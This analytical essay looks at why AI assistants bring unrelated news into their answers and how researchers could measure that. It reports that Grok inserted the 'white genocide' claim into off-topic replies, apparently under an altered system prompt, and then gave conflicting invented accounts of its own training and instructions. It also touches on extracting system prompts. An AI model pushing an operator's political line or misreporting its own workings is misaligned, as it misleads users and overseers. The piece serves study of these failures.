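Grok gave at least four conflicting explanations. On Wednesday it told several users that xAI had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. On Thursday morning it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025) quotes Grok telling the site that a training update had given too much weight to the "white genocide" topic because it was getting so much engagement on X, and that this had triggered a rule about adding context. Grok gave Straight Arrow News a vaguer version about wrongly weighted instructions in the training data, reported in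 *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa*. After xAI's statement, Grok blamed a "rogue employee".

Of Grok's explanations, only the one it gave Mediaite would make this a case of popular news getting into unrelated answers. The technical detail in that explanation makes it sound like inside knowledge, but a model has no record of its own training to consult unless someone puts one in its context. xAI also blamed the prompt in its statement, not a training update.

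Grok's explanations also seem to have drawn on what other people were writing. CNBC noted that Wednesday's answers referred to posts on X and press reports about the fault. One reply, which VentureBeat published the same day, cited an X post from that afternoon for the idea that Musk was behind the instruction. So Grok's repetition of a popular theory added little or no evidence that the theory was true.

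Zeynep Tufekci, a columnist at the New York Times, posted a screenshot containing a more specific claim. It shows a Grok reply with what the reply labels the verbatim instruction from its system prompt. The quoted text tells Grok to accept the genocide as real and reflect this view in responses, "even if the query is unrelated". It also tells Grok to acknowledge that the issue is complex and to be skeptical of mainstream accounts.

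Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* goes too far in arguing that this text could be accurate only by accident, on the grounds that Grok produces whatever response looks most normal. Models can copy text out of their context, and extraction depends on it. The screenshot is still weak evidence, because it shows a single reply from a model that also had speculation about its instructions in its context. It would have been much stronger evidence if several people had independently gotten the same wording with search off.

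The quoted text only partly fits Grok's behaviour. It explains why Grok raised the subject in reply to unrelated questions and repeatedly remarked on its complexity. But Grok ended the baseball reply by stating that mainstream analyses find no conclusive evidence of genocide, and in the HBO reply it was skeptical of both sides. If Grok had received this instruction, it followed the part about raising the subject more closely than the part about accepting the claim.

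### News, leakage or obedience

Grok brought up white South Africans in replies about baseball. It reads posts on X, where they had been a major subject since Monday, so a reader who knew only this might well have concluded that the story had filled Grok's search results.

The replies fit that explanation less well. The baseball and HBO replies didn't mention the refugees, who were the actual news, and instead repeated a fixed set of points about farm attacks, the song and the courts. The four screenshots that first drew attention to the problem were variations on one passage. If the stray material had come from search results, it should have differed between baseball, HBO and a photo of a dog. It is also hard to explain why the problem was so frequent, since irrelevant search results usually do no visible harm.

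xAI's statement gives a cause that accounts for all this. Somebody put a direction about a political topic into the system prompt, which every request to the Grok account on X included. The refugees may have been the reason why that person cared about the topic, but the news did not have to get into Grok's context through search.

The statement leaves open whether Grok obeyed the direction or leaked it. A direction to give "a specific response on a political topic" could mean either of two things:

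1. **Raise the subject in every reply.** The text in Tufekci's screenshot is of this kind. Grok would then have done as it was told, and the episode would reveal nothing about its ability to judge relevance.
2. **Give this response when somebody asks about South Africa.** In that case the direction did not apply to HBO, and Grok's replies were leakage on a very large scale.

The second reading is plausible. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to a system prompt, especially when it conflicts with other instructions. After Grok's antisemitic replies two months later, Patrick Hall of George Washington University said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. But the first reading better explains replies in which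 the subject came up almost every time.

Only the altered text could settle this, and xAI did not release it. According to The Decoder, the company had already restored the previous prompt when it announced that it would publish its prompts. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* says that xAI did not identify the person responsible. Gizmodo found the timing suspicious because the incident came a day after Grok had contradicted Musk, but acknowledged that it had no proof he was involved. xAI also did not explain why users noticed the replies on Wednesday afternoon if the change took effect before dawn.

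Something besides the prompt may also have influenced Grok's answers. In February 2025, its prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed that instruction, but The Decoder reports that Grok's answers to the same questions were still milder in April. A change to the model's training could explain this.

### News notes with a condition

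Anthropic's system prompts for Claude include news and instructions on when to use it. The May 2025 prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 contained the result of the 2024 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris, and an instruction not to mention it "unless it is relevant to the user's query". Anthropic kept this condition in the prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 later that year.

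All four models had a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025, two months after the election, but Willison explains that their training data also contained a lot of text about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Without the note, a model could deny that he was president. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still included a statement that Trump was president. Anthropic dropped it from the prompt for Opus 4.7 in April, when the cutoff moved to January 2026.

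More recent prompts differ. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes the notice about the suspension of two other models in June 2026. Willison (2026) quoted it on 9 August, and it was still there in the version Anthropic dated 9 November. The September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has neither the notice nor an election note, probably because Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to the end of June, while that of Opus 5 stops at the end of May.

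The two notes also set different conditions for mentioning the news. The election note forbids Claude from bringing up the result where it isn't relevant. The Opus 5 notice tells Claude to confirm the suspension if somebody asks. It doesn't explicitly tell Claude to stay silent if nobody does, though a sensible reader would infer that.

A condition of this kind requires the model to judge relevance in every conversation, because the software always inserts the election note. The note is clearly relevant to a list of recent presidents and irrelevant to a recipe. A short story set in Washington in 2025 is harder to judge, because the prompt does not specify whether the note is relevant whenever it shares a subject with the request or only when it would change the answer.

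The operator's software can instead decide when to include a line, as it does with the one about real-time search in Grok's template. When the software leaves a line out, the model can't misuse it. Anthropic could have inserted the election note only for questions containing words like "election" or "president". But that rule would miss a user asking how to address a letter to the White House, and Claude might then have named the wrong person. The model can recognize that the answer depends on the election, which is a good reason to leave the decision to it.

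The condition doesn't prove that Claude had been bringing up the election unprompted, or that telling a model not to mention something works. Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which often hint that somebody has already done what the sign warns against. Anthropic could equally have added the condition as a precaution.

### The skateboarding axolotl

Examples in a system prompt can also turn up in replies. Anthropic included one in the Fable 5.1 prompt to show Claude how to refuse a copyrighted character politely. In the example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the assistant declines to draw Sonic but offers a grinning, comet-tailed axolotl on a skateboard instead.

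In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes submitting the same request to Claude. It declined in the same words, offered the same axolotl, and then drew it. In the two sentences he quotes, Claude changed only one word from the example, replacing "grinding" with "blazing" to describe how the animal moved across the letters.

This is good evidence that an example can determine a reply to the request it illustrates. Even for that request, copying the example is arguably a small failure. In its note on the example, Anthropic praises the reply for delivering an original design. The parent needed an original design, but not that particular one, and Claude copied the example's details along with its pattern.

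The reply Willison got is much weaker evidence about unrelated requests. His question used the example's wording, so nothing else in the prompt could have matched it better, and following the example was close to what the prompt asked for. He also reports only one reply. He wondered whether Fable 5.1 would now be very slightly more likely to think about axolotls in general, which is the question that matters for leakage. Any such effect would probably be largest in open-ended tasks such as stories. But if an axolotl normally appeared in one story in 1,000 and the example doubled that, detecting the difference reliably would take tens of thousands of stories.

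Willison keeps a public record of changes to Claude's prompts, with summaries written by an OpenAI model. He chose that model partly because Claude's prompt might affect how Claude summarizes it.

### What published prompts leave out

Readers can't tell whether a stray remark came from Claude's system prompt just by reading the published version. Anthropic calls the prompts it publishes the "core" prompts. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, its answer included detailed rules that were not in the published prompt. According to Claude, the core prompt is followed by other blocks, depending on which features are on, that cover memory, past chats, web search, citations and file creation.

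This is also a model's account of itself, but it has more support than Grok's. In 2025, Willison found unpublished search instructions in a prompt someone had extracted, and the tool descriptions he obtained in April 2026 were also missing from the published text.

Some of the operator's text appears later in the conversation. In long conversations, for example, Anthropic may attach a reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. A published prompt can therefore show that a piece of text was in the context, but a subject missing from the prompt may still have been in the context.

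### Golden Gate Claude

A model can also repeatedly bring up a subject that appears nowhere in its context. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public briefly try a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of activity inside the model that normally became strong when the text was about the bridge. They kept this activity strong in every conversation, so the model replied as though the bridge were always under discussion.

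No text in the context caused the remarks about the bridge, so they were not context contamination. Deleting the system prompt or turning off search would not have stopped them.

Riedl told 404 Media that xAI might have changed Grok in a similar way, though he thought this could not happen by accident. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought a changed prompt was more likely. He argued that a subtler change to the model's internal weights would affect only relevant questions and take much longer to make. Golden Gate Claude is a counterexample to his first claim, since a change inside the model did affect unrelated questions. His point about time is stronger, because Grok's behaviour appeared and disappeared within about a day, and editing a prompt takes minutes. But it is not conclusive, since a company can also switch back to an earlier version of a model quickly.

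### Telling the causes apart from outside

People who see only the replies can still look for differences between these causes. The table includes mixed-up requests, which might explain Grok's December 2025 replies.

| Cause | Pattern in the replies | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| News from a search or thread | Follows the coverage, with details that change as the story develops | Ask again in a new conversation with search off |
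| Leakage from the system prompt | The same few facts on any subject, but only now and then | Ask through the API, without the operator's prompt |
| Obedience to an instruction | The same points in most replies, with a sudden start and end | Ask through the API, then ask several accounts for the prompt |
| A change inside the model | The same subject everywhere, starting with a new version | Ask through the API and see whether it persists |
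| Requests matched with the wrong context | The answer to the user's own question is usually missing | Look for the question that the reply would have answered |

The details in a reply are often the best clue to where its material came from. If a reply includes something from the past hour, it almost certainly drew on live material, since operators rarely rewrite a system prompt that fast. Repeating a months-old notice almost word for word suggests that the text came from the prompt. It is harder to tell whether the assistant is leaking the prompt or obeying it, because the same text can cause both. A subject that appears in nearly every reply suggests an instruction to mention it, but a badly worded condition could have the same result.

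The API test has its own weaknesses. The provider may add a hidden prompt to API requests, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025, or offer a different version of the model from the one in the app. The test also works only while the fault lasts. On 14 May, VentureBeat's reporter asked xAI whether Grok's replies about South Africa also occurred through its API. A developer could have checked that afternoon by sending the question about HBO through the API a few dozen times.

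## How to measure an intrusion rate

No published study seems to have counted how often assistants bring recent news into unrelated answers. The audit by Suzgun and colleagues, for example, contained only news questions. The closest studies measure how often assistants bring stored facts about the user into answers that don't need them. Most of their methods would also work for news, but the results are easy to misread.

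Screenshots can't establish an intrusion rate because they don't show the total number of replies or how many intrusions went unreported. Suppose journalists find three intrusions on a day when an assistant answers a million questions unrelated to the news. The rate is 0.0003% if there were no others, but 0.3% if the journalists found only one in every 1,000. Screenshots probably also exaggerate the severity of a typical intrusion, since people are more likely to share a reply that is entirely about a shooting than one that mentions it in a single clause.

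### What the rate measures

The intrusion rate is the share of replies to off-topic questions that contain an intrusion, under stated conditions, including the assistant and its version, the event, the time since it happened, and the questions. The choice of questions alone can change the rate greatly. Suppose an assistant's rate is 0.1% on factual questions and 2% on requests for stories. A test with 90% factual questions and 10% story requests would give a rate of 0.29%, while one with equal numbers of each would give 1.05%.

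An intrusion rate should measure only the off-topic mentions caused by the event's material, so it requires comparing replies to the same questions with and without that material in the context. If *p₁* is the share of replies with an off-topic mention when the material is present, and *p₀* is the share when it is absent, the effect of the material is *p₁* − *p₀*.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *HUSH-Bench* to study stored conversations. They gave four models 2,400 everyday requests, such as one for a quiet Saturday plan, with and without a history in which the user had disclosed something private. A language model acting as a judge then scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how much it used the history without being asked to. Average scores were 0.3 or lower without the history and between 11 and 83 with all of it, depending on the model. Since the requests were identical,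 the history must have caused the difference.

The intrusion rate depends on both what search retrieves and what the model mentions. Suppose search brings reports of a shooting into the context for 1% of unrelated questions, and the model mentions the shooting in 2% of those cases. The intrusion rate is then 1% × 2% = 0.02%. Halving either figure would halve the rate, but a better search engine would lower the first figure, while a better model would lower the second. A developer who logs the context can measure both.

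The log has to include everything the model received about the event. Xu and colleagues tested three memory systems that passed only selected notes to the model. The private disclosure they were tracking reached the model in 23–30% of cases, but the scores were about as high when it didn't, probably because other sensitive notes or summaries had reached the model instead. Likewise, a researcher who tracked one article about a shooting could overlook a dozen others.

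### Testing with a real event

The researcher should settle on the questions before the event happens, so that nobody can later pick the ones that work best. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) suggests a useful way to sort them, by labeling a stored fact "ignore", "support" or "dominate" according to how likely the user would be to think of it when making the request. A liking for Sichuan food would be "ignore" for a question about the weather. For ordering dinner it would be "support", because it might help, while being vegetarian would be "dominate", because it would always matter.

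For the Bondi Beach attack, the question about Oracle belongs in the first group, a question about Sydney's tourist industry in the second, and a request for a picnic spot near the beach that evening in the third. Only the first group should count towards the intrusion rate. The third is still worth testing because an assistant that never mentioned the news would have an intrusion rate of zero but would recommend a picnic spot near the beach without mentioning the attack.

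A model that is good at leaving out irrelevant stored facts may still fail to use relevant ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on requests where a stored fact was irrelevant and on requests where it was useful. GPT-4o was among the best at leaving out irrelevant facts, failing on 13% of the first kind of request, but it failed to make full use of relevant facts on 53% of the second. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second.

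The simplest test compares replies from the days before a real event with replies from the days after. Suzgun and colleagues ran six assistants in parallel each day, so that each had access to much the same web, and released their code. Replacing their news questions with unrelated ones would turn their audit into a test for intrusions.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the operator changes the model or the system prompt in the same week. To check for this, the researcher can also count mentions of an older story that the new coverage is unlikely to bring up. Suppose off-topic mentions of a new shooting rise from 0 to 12 per 1,000 replies, and off-topic mentions of a flood two years ago rise from 1 to 4. Something has made the assistant more likely to mention disasters in general. If it added 3 mentions of the shooting, as it did for the flood, the new coverage accounts for about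 9 of the 12.

Asking the same questions with search on and off removes the problem of timing. But switching search off removes useful pages along with those about the shooting, which could change the answers. It also leaves in place any news in the system prompt or stored notes. A narrower test would remove only the pages about the shooting. Developers using Grok could approximate this by setting the date limits on its X search to exclude everything posted since the shooting began, although the limits don't cover fetched threads.

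### Testing with an invented event

Planting an invented event in a test feed gives the cleanest result. A researcher might write twenty reports about a fire on a ferry called the Merrin Dawn and have a private search tool return them alongside real pages. No model could have learned about the fire in training, so *p₀* is zero and every mention must come from the planted text. The reports should stay off the public web, where they would be misinformation.

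The planted text also lets the researcher vary one thing at a time:

- **Age:** the reports could be an hour, a day or a week old.
- **Volume:** they could make up one, four or twelve of 20 search results.
- **Position:** they could come first, in the middle or just before the question.
- **Channel:** they could arrive as search results, a thread, a stored note or a line in the system prompt.

Three ages, three volumes, three positions and four channels make 108 combinations, so testing each one on 1,000 replies would take 108,000 replies. A smaller plan assigns a random combination to each of 12,000 replies, which gives about 4,000 replies for each age, volume and position and 3,000 for each channel. This works well for measuring the average effect of each factor but poorly for measuring how factors interact, such as whether position matters more when there are many reports. Some combinations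 are also unrealistic, since no operator would put twelve copies of a news story in a system prompt.

Two control conditions would help interpret the results. The first replaces the reports with neutral text of the same length, because added text on any subject can weaken an answer. The second deliberately attaches search results from another request to the question, to show what replies look like after such a mix-up. A mix-up of this kind might explain Grok's answer about Oracle.

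A model might treat an invented event differently from a real one. Real events are covered by many outlets with conflicting details, and the model may already know the places and people involved. Testing with both kinds of event would show whether the difference affects the intrusion rate.

### Grading the replies

A stray clause and a missing answer are both intrusions, but they do very different amounts of harm. The researcher should therefore count at least three grades separately:

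| Grade | What the reply contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | A complete answer with a stray phrase or sentence | A recipe that refers to "this difficult week" after the ferry fire |
| Added paragraph | A complete answer followed by a passage on the event | A baseball statistic, then a paragraph on the fire |
| Replaced answer | The event instead of an answer | A summary of the fire in reply to a question about Oracle |

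Averaging the grades into one score would hide the difference between an assistant with 12 passing mentions and one with four replaced answers. Finer scales are harder to use consistently. When Pulipaka and colleagues had three judge models grade 30 samples, all three gave the same score 40% of the time on a five-point scale and 13% of the time on a ten-point scale.

Graders should not know which replies were written with material about the event in context. Xu and colleagues withheld this information from their judge, but they point out that a reply's content can reveal it. With news, any mention of the event reveals it. Counting mentions also misses silent changes, such as omissions. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), for example, models left out important information because of a stored note.

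### How many replies are enough

Suppose 12 of 1,000 replies contain an off-topic mention with the event's material in the context, and 2 of 1,000 do without it. The difference is 1.2% − 0.2% = 1.0 percentage point. Its standard error is

√(0.012 × 0.988 / 1,000 + 0.002 × 0.998 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0037,

or 0.37 points. The approximate 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The material very probably has an effect, but the effect could be a third of the estimate or nearly twice as large.

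This calculation treats the replies as independent, which they aren't if the researcher asks the same questions repeatedly. Suppose the 1,000 replies come from 100 questions asked ten times each. If replies to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. If the same factor applies to both groups, the interval widens to −0.2 to 2.2 points, and the researcher can no longer rule out an effect of zero. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would avoid this.

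Pulipaka and colleagues handle repeated replies with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data to see how much the result varies. Each time they draw a request, they include all its replies, so the confidence interval reflects the number of requests.

A thousand replies about one shooting give a precise intrusion rate for that shooting, but they don't show how the assistant would handle an election or an earthquake. Testing ten events with 300 replies each usually gives a better estimate for news in general than testing one event with 3,000.

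A test that finds no intrusions only sets an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent replies is (1 − *p*)^3000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so that is the upper limit at 95% confidence. At a rate just under that limit, an assistant that answers a million unrelated questions a day would still produce almost 1,000 intrusions.

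Researchers also have to decide whether to count bad replies or requests that get at least one bad reply. Pulipaka and colleagues generated three replies to each request and counted the request as a failure if any reply was bad. On the requests with irrelevant stored facts, the median failure rate across the 18 models was 53%. With one reply per request, their results give a median of 28%. Grok 4's rate was 86% with three replies and 55% with one. Counting requests makes sense if one bad reply is serious enough, but a user who asks once faces the lower rate.

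### When the judge makes mistakes

Thousands of replies are too many for people to read closely, so researchers usually rely on a judge model. Its errors matter most when the failure is rare. Suppose the true intrusion rate is 0.2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of intrusions. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of clean replies. Out of 100,000 replies, the results would be:

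| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intrusion | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean reply | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

The judge would report a rate of about 1.2%, six times the true rate, and 85% of its flags would be wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the reported rate for both kinds of error. If the judge flags a share *r* of all replies, catches a share *s* of intrusions and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean replies, then

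true rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The correction gives (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.2%, as it should. But it depends on knowing the false-positive rate, *f*, almost exactly. If the researcher thought *f* was 0.9%, the estimate would be 0.31%, and at 1.1% it would be 0.09%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 points takes about 38,000 hand-labelled clean replies.

Having people check only the replies that the judge flags takes much less work. In a test with 10,000 replies, the judge would flag about 118, and people would confirm about 18 of them. Dividing 18 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 20 intrusions, or 0.2% of replies. The researcher still needs to know the sensitivity, but could estimate it by inserting stray news passages into a few hundred ordinary replies and counting how many the judge catches.

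An invented event makes this even easier, because a text search for "Merrin Dawn" would produce almost no false alarms. The search would miss a reply that mentioned only "the ferry tragedy", so the judge would still be useful as a second check.

Judge errors can also distort a comparison between two conditions. If the judge were equally accurate with and without the event's material, a true difference of 1.0 point would shrink only to 0.89. Unequal accuracy distorts the comparison much more. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system raises the share of good replies by 2.0 points, but the judge is three points less sensitive on the new version's replies, so the measured change is a fall of 0.25 points. The remedy is to have people label a sample from each condition.

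A judge's accuracy can also differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify using one set of error rates for several models. In a check of 52 replies, PersistBench's judge flagged 17 of the 20 that a person considered failures and 8 of the other 32, a false-positive rate of 25%. The rate must have been far lower for GPT-5.2, because the judge flagged only 1.5% of that model's replies when there was one reply per request. Correcting every model's results with the 25% rate would give GPT-5.2 a negative failure rate.

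### The nearest measurement

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures over-personalization, the unnecessary or excessive use of stored facts about the user. In one example, a user named Evan asks what role young voters play in elections. GPT-4o-mini answers, then compares each young vote to Evan's "small healthy swaps" and asks whether his children are interested in politics. Evan had mentioned his diet and his children in earlier conversations, but the answer didn't need either.

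The benchmark has 1,700 items based on long conversations involving 20 speakers. There are 882 items on repetition, 400 on sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and 418 on irrelevance. The irrelevance items are of two types:

- **Fully irrelevant (318 items):** the question has nothing to do with the user's interests. For example, someone who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS.
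- **Baiting (100 items):** the question seems related to the user's interests but isn't. For example, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover.

The judge, also GPT-4o-mini, gave each reply a score from 0 to 1, where 1 meant relevant and free of unnecessary personal references. On the fully irrelevant items, GPT-4o-mini averaged 99.9 out of 100 without any stored facts. Its score fell to 77.6 with simple retrieval, which looks up similar passages from past conversations, and to 38.0 with MemU, a memory system that extracts and organizes facts about the user. The other five models scored 53–73 with simple retrieval and 24–29 with MemU.

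One reason is that the memory systems returned notes even when none fitted the question, as searches for a fixed number of results do. They retrieved up to five notes per question, and on the fully irrelevant items, most of those notes had little similarity to the question.

### Why these scores are not rates

If the average score is 38.0, the share of replies that contained an irrelevant fact could be anywhere from 62% to 100%. It can't be lower than 62% because no reply can lose more than one point. It would be 62% if those replies scored zero and the rest were perfect, and 100% if every reply had one mild lapse and scored 0.38.

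The scores are also only a rough guide to how irrelevant people would find a reply. On 200 replies, the judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.68 with human ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning reached 0.74 but cost nearly 90 times as much.

Even an exact share of bad replies on a benchmark would not show how often ordinary users meet the problem. For their benchmark, Hu, Long and colleagues had annotators compare replies written with and without stored facts, and kept a question only if the stored facts made the reply worse. They left out about 60% of the questions reviewed this way. The prompt also told models to act as the user's friend and to include personal information when relevant.

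PersistBench has a similar bias. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of request and stored facts that caused failures in three models, then tested the best candidates on three others. This is a good way to find weaknesses and compare models. But the median failure rate of 53% doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use, because the requests were selected for causing failures.

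In a control experiment with 50 requests, the researchers replaced the stored facts with facts from other, randomly chosen items. Across the models they tested, failure rates fell from 4–59.5% to 2–20%. Most of the failures therefore depended on stored facts that fitted the request well enough for the model to use them.

The later benchmarks involve harder judgments. HUSH-Bench covers private information that may be on topic but that the user has given no reason to mention, and *PairPref* (2026) covers how a stored preference should affect an answer in the current situation. Neither reports how often irrelevant facts appear in ordinary use.

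### What filtering achieved and cost

Hu, Long and colleagues also tested five ways to process the stored facts or the draft answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini with two memory systems, MemU and MemOS. The irrelevance scores are for the fully irrelevant items. The recall scores are from LoCoMo, which tests how well an assistant uses facts from long conversations. Higher scores are better on both measures.

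| Method | Irrelevance, MemU | Recall, MemU | Irrelevance, MemOS | Recall, MemOS | Added delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 38.0 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 77.9 | – |
| Tell the model to keep only useful facts | 66.2 | 56.9 | 63.7 | 74.2 | 1.2 s |
| Show it examples of filtering, with reasoning | 79.5 | 53.6 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 3.2 s |
| Have it extract relevant notes | 70.9 | 56.8 | 77.3 | 75.1 | 1.0 s |
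| Have it summarize key findings | 43.2 | 57.0 | 43.6 | 77.9 | 2.3 s |
| Have it criticize and rewrite its answer | 41.7 | 69.9 | 46.6 | 84.1 | 4.1 s |

The paper concludes that no method greatly reduces over-personalization while preserving recall, based on overall scores that include repetition and sycophancy. The results for plainly unrelated questions are more encouraging. Extracting relevant notes raised the irrelevance score by about 33 points with both memory systems. It lowered recall by about three points with MemOS and not at all with MemU, and it added one second to a reply that took roughly three.

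Filtering was much less effective on the baiting items. The best result with MemU was 49.8, up from 37.4. In one case, a user who had talked about playing with their dogs asked for a fun way to spend a free afternoon. The filter marked all the notes about the dogs as relevant, and the assistant recommended a trip to the dog park. The filter also made little difference to simple retrieval, where irrelevance scores on the unrelated questions stayed between 74 and 81 whichever method the researchers used.

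A minimum similarity score prevents more intrusions, but it also causes many more failures on requests that need a stored fact. Pulipaka and colleagues tested five models, raising the threshold for including a stored fact from 0 to 0.6. Failures on requests with irrelevant facts fell from 50% to zero, but failures on requests that needed a stored fact rose from 20% to 97%, leaving the assistant with practically no memory. Having a language model choose the facts had smaller effects in both directions, with failures on the first kind of request falling from 50% to 31% and failures on the second rising from 19% to 27%.

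In the simplest remedy, Xu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt urging restraint. The average score for unrequested use of the history dropped from 72.0 to 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 0.1 or lower for the other three models. But none of the 2,400 requests needed the private information, so the test couldn't show whether the sentence would also stop a model from mentioning something useful. An operator who tried this with news would have to check that the assistant still warned people about an attack near their picnic spot.

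### From stored facts to news

Stored facts about a user and news stories both reach the model as text that may be irrelevant to the question, so the same measurements and filters apply to both. The intrusion rates measured for stored facts are much less transferable to news. Facts about a user can plausibly shape almost any advice, and operators provide them so that the assistant will use them. A story about a ferry fire is rarely relevant to a question about spreadsheets. This suggests that news intrudes less often than stored facts do in the benchmarks' headline figures.

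However, when Xu and colleagues gave the models sensitive history that came from a different test case and wasn't needed for the request, the average scores for unrequested use ranged from 7 to 63, compared with 2 or lower for a relevant but ordinary preference. If models are less likely to leave out striking material, a mass shooting might intrude more than a taste for Sichuan food. But the two conditions also differed in relevance and format, and the judge's instructions allowed for ordinary personalization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how striking the material was.

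The random swaps in PersistBench are the best available stand-in for unrelated news, because nobody chose those facts to fit the request. The lowest failure rate, 2%, applies only when the irrelevant text is already in the context. If search brought the news into the context for only 1% of unrelated questions, a 2% chance of using it would give an intrusion rate of 0.02%. A researcher testing the live product would then need about 15,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one intrusion. If the researcher planted an invented event in every context, about 150 replies would be enough.

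## Whether a model controls what it treats as relevant

How often a model brings unrelated news into its answers doesn't show whether it can distinguish relevant news from irrelevant news. If it can't, something else has to choose its material. If the model can make the distinction but includes irrelevant news anyway, the remedy is to make its replies depend on that distinction.

A relevance judgment is a model's assessment, stated or implicit, of whether a piece of material bears on the question. The argument that such judgments don't control what a model writes has three premises:

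1. Asked directly, the model would judge the event irrelevant to the question.
2. The model's reply to the question includes the event anyway.
3. If the model's judgment governed its reply, the reply would leave the event out.

It follows that the judgment does not govern the reply.

A single bad reply could satisfy all three premises, but it would show only that the model's control is imperfect. A model that uses 60% of the passages it judges relevant and 0.1% of those it judges irrelevant has strong control. If it received one irrelevant passage with each question, it would still go off topic 1,000 times in a million replies. A model that used 20% of the relevant passages and 15% of the irrelevant ones would have very little control.

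### What the model would say if asked

In the known cases, nobody seems to have checked whether the model would judge the news it brought up to be relevant. The closest thing to a check came in May 2025, when users complained that South Africa was irrelevant to their questions, and Grok apologized and then returned to the subject. This could mean that Grok judged the subject irrelevant but couldn't keep it out of its answers. However, the apology is weak evidence of any judgment Grok made before users complained, because assistants tend to agree with complaints and Grok gave conflicting explanations of its behavior that week.

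A model should find it easy to tell that a plainly unrelated story is irrelevant. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) tested three models on non-relevant documents from different depths of a search ranking. All three were better at rejecting documents from ranks 700–800 than from the top 100. A report on a shooting, for example, would rank far down in any sensible search for information about Oracle's debt.

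In borderline cases, a model's judgment of relevance depends on how the prompt is worded. The prompt in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) reserves the top score for a passage that is clearly dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer or all the key information. With a prompt that asked whether the passage was "related" to the query, the model would presumably accept many more passages. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that the quality of the judgments varied with the model and the description of what the searcher wanted.

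Even a passage's length can affect how relevant a model judges it to be. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), researchers made passages longer or shorter without changing their meaning. Longer versions of barely relevant passages scored higher, and summaries scored lower. A full article on a shooting might therefore score higher than its headline, though probably not high enough to seem relevant to Oracle.

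Asking a model whether something is relevant may also create the judgment. In Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers used a tool that lists the words a model's internal state disposes it to say. They asked a model either to continue a short passage or to say when its events took place, then showed it the passage. The model correctly continued the passage in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in its internal state only when the question was about time.

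A model can thus act on a property before it has labeled it, and can produce the label because someone asks. It might likewise conclude that the shooting is irrelevant only when asked, and not while it is writing about Oracle.

### What the model saw and what the operator told it

The second premise holds only if the model received the user's question. In the Oracle case, a mix-up in Grok's software could have kept the question from reaching the model.

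The third premise holds only if nothing else gave the model a reason to mention the event. It is false for the replies about South Africa if the altered system prompt told Grok to raise the subject everywhere.

Instructions can strongly affect whether a model answers from what it already knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a model to answer only from the text they supplied, then gave it three true but off-topic passages. It declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it got 83.7% of the questions right.

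The same experiment is evidence against the claim that models can never control what they use. The model never used the off-topic passages in an answer, so it must have detected that they didn't contain one. That assessment determined the reply because the instruction made the reply depend on whether the passages contained an answer.

Neither Grok case is known to satisfy all three premises. Controlled experiments can come closer to satisfying them, because researchers know which question the model received and what else was in its context.

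### How passive exposure changes decisions

*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence. It covers passive exposure, in which a model encounters extra content during a task without being told to endorse it. The researchers gave models the same task with and without this content and compared their choices.

In the first type of task, eight models made 24 everyday decisions between a more cautious and a less cautious action. In one, an arts centre with a new way of folding greeting cards can try it on ten sets first or use it on all eighty at once. Before the question, the model read an invented report on industrial workshops that had changed their procedures. In one version of the report, the new procedures worked at first but later failed. In the other, they kept working.

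Without a report, the models chose the less cautious action 43.4% of the time. Reports of failure lowered this rate by an average of 24.6 percentage points, and reports of success raised it by 25.3 points. In all eight models, the majority choice depended on which report they were given.

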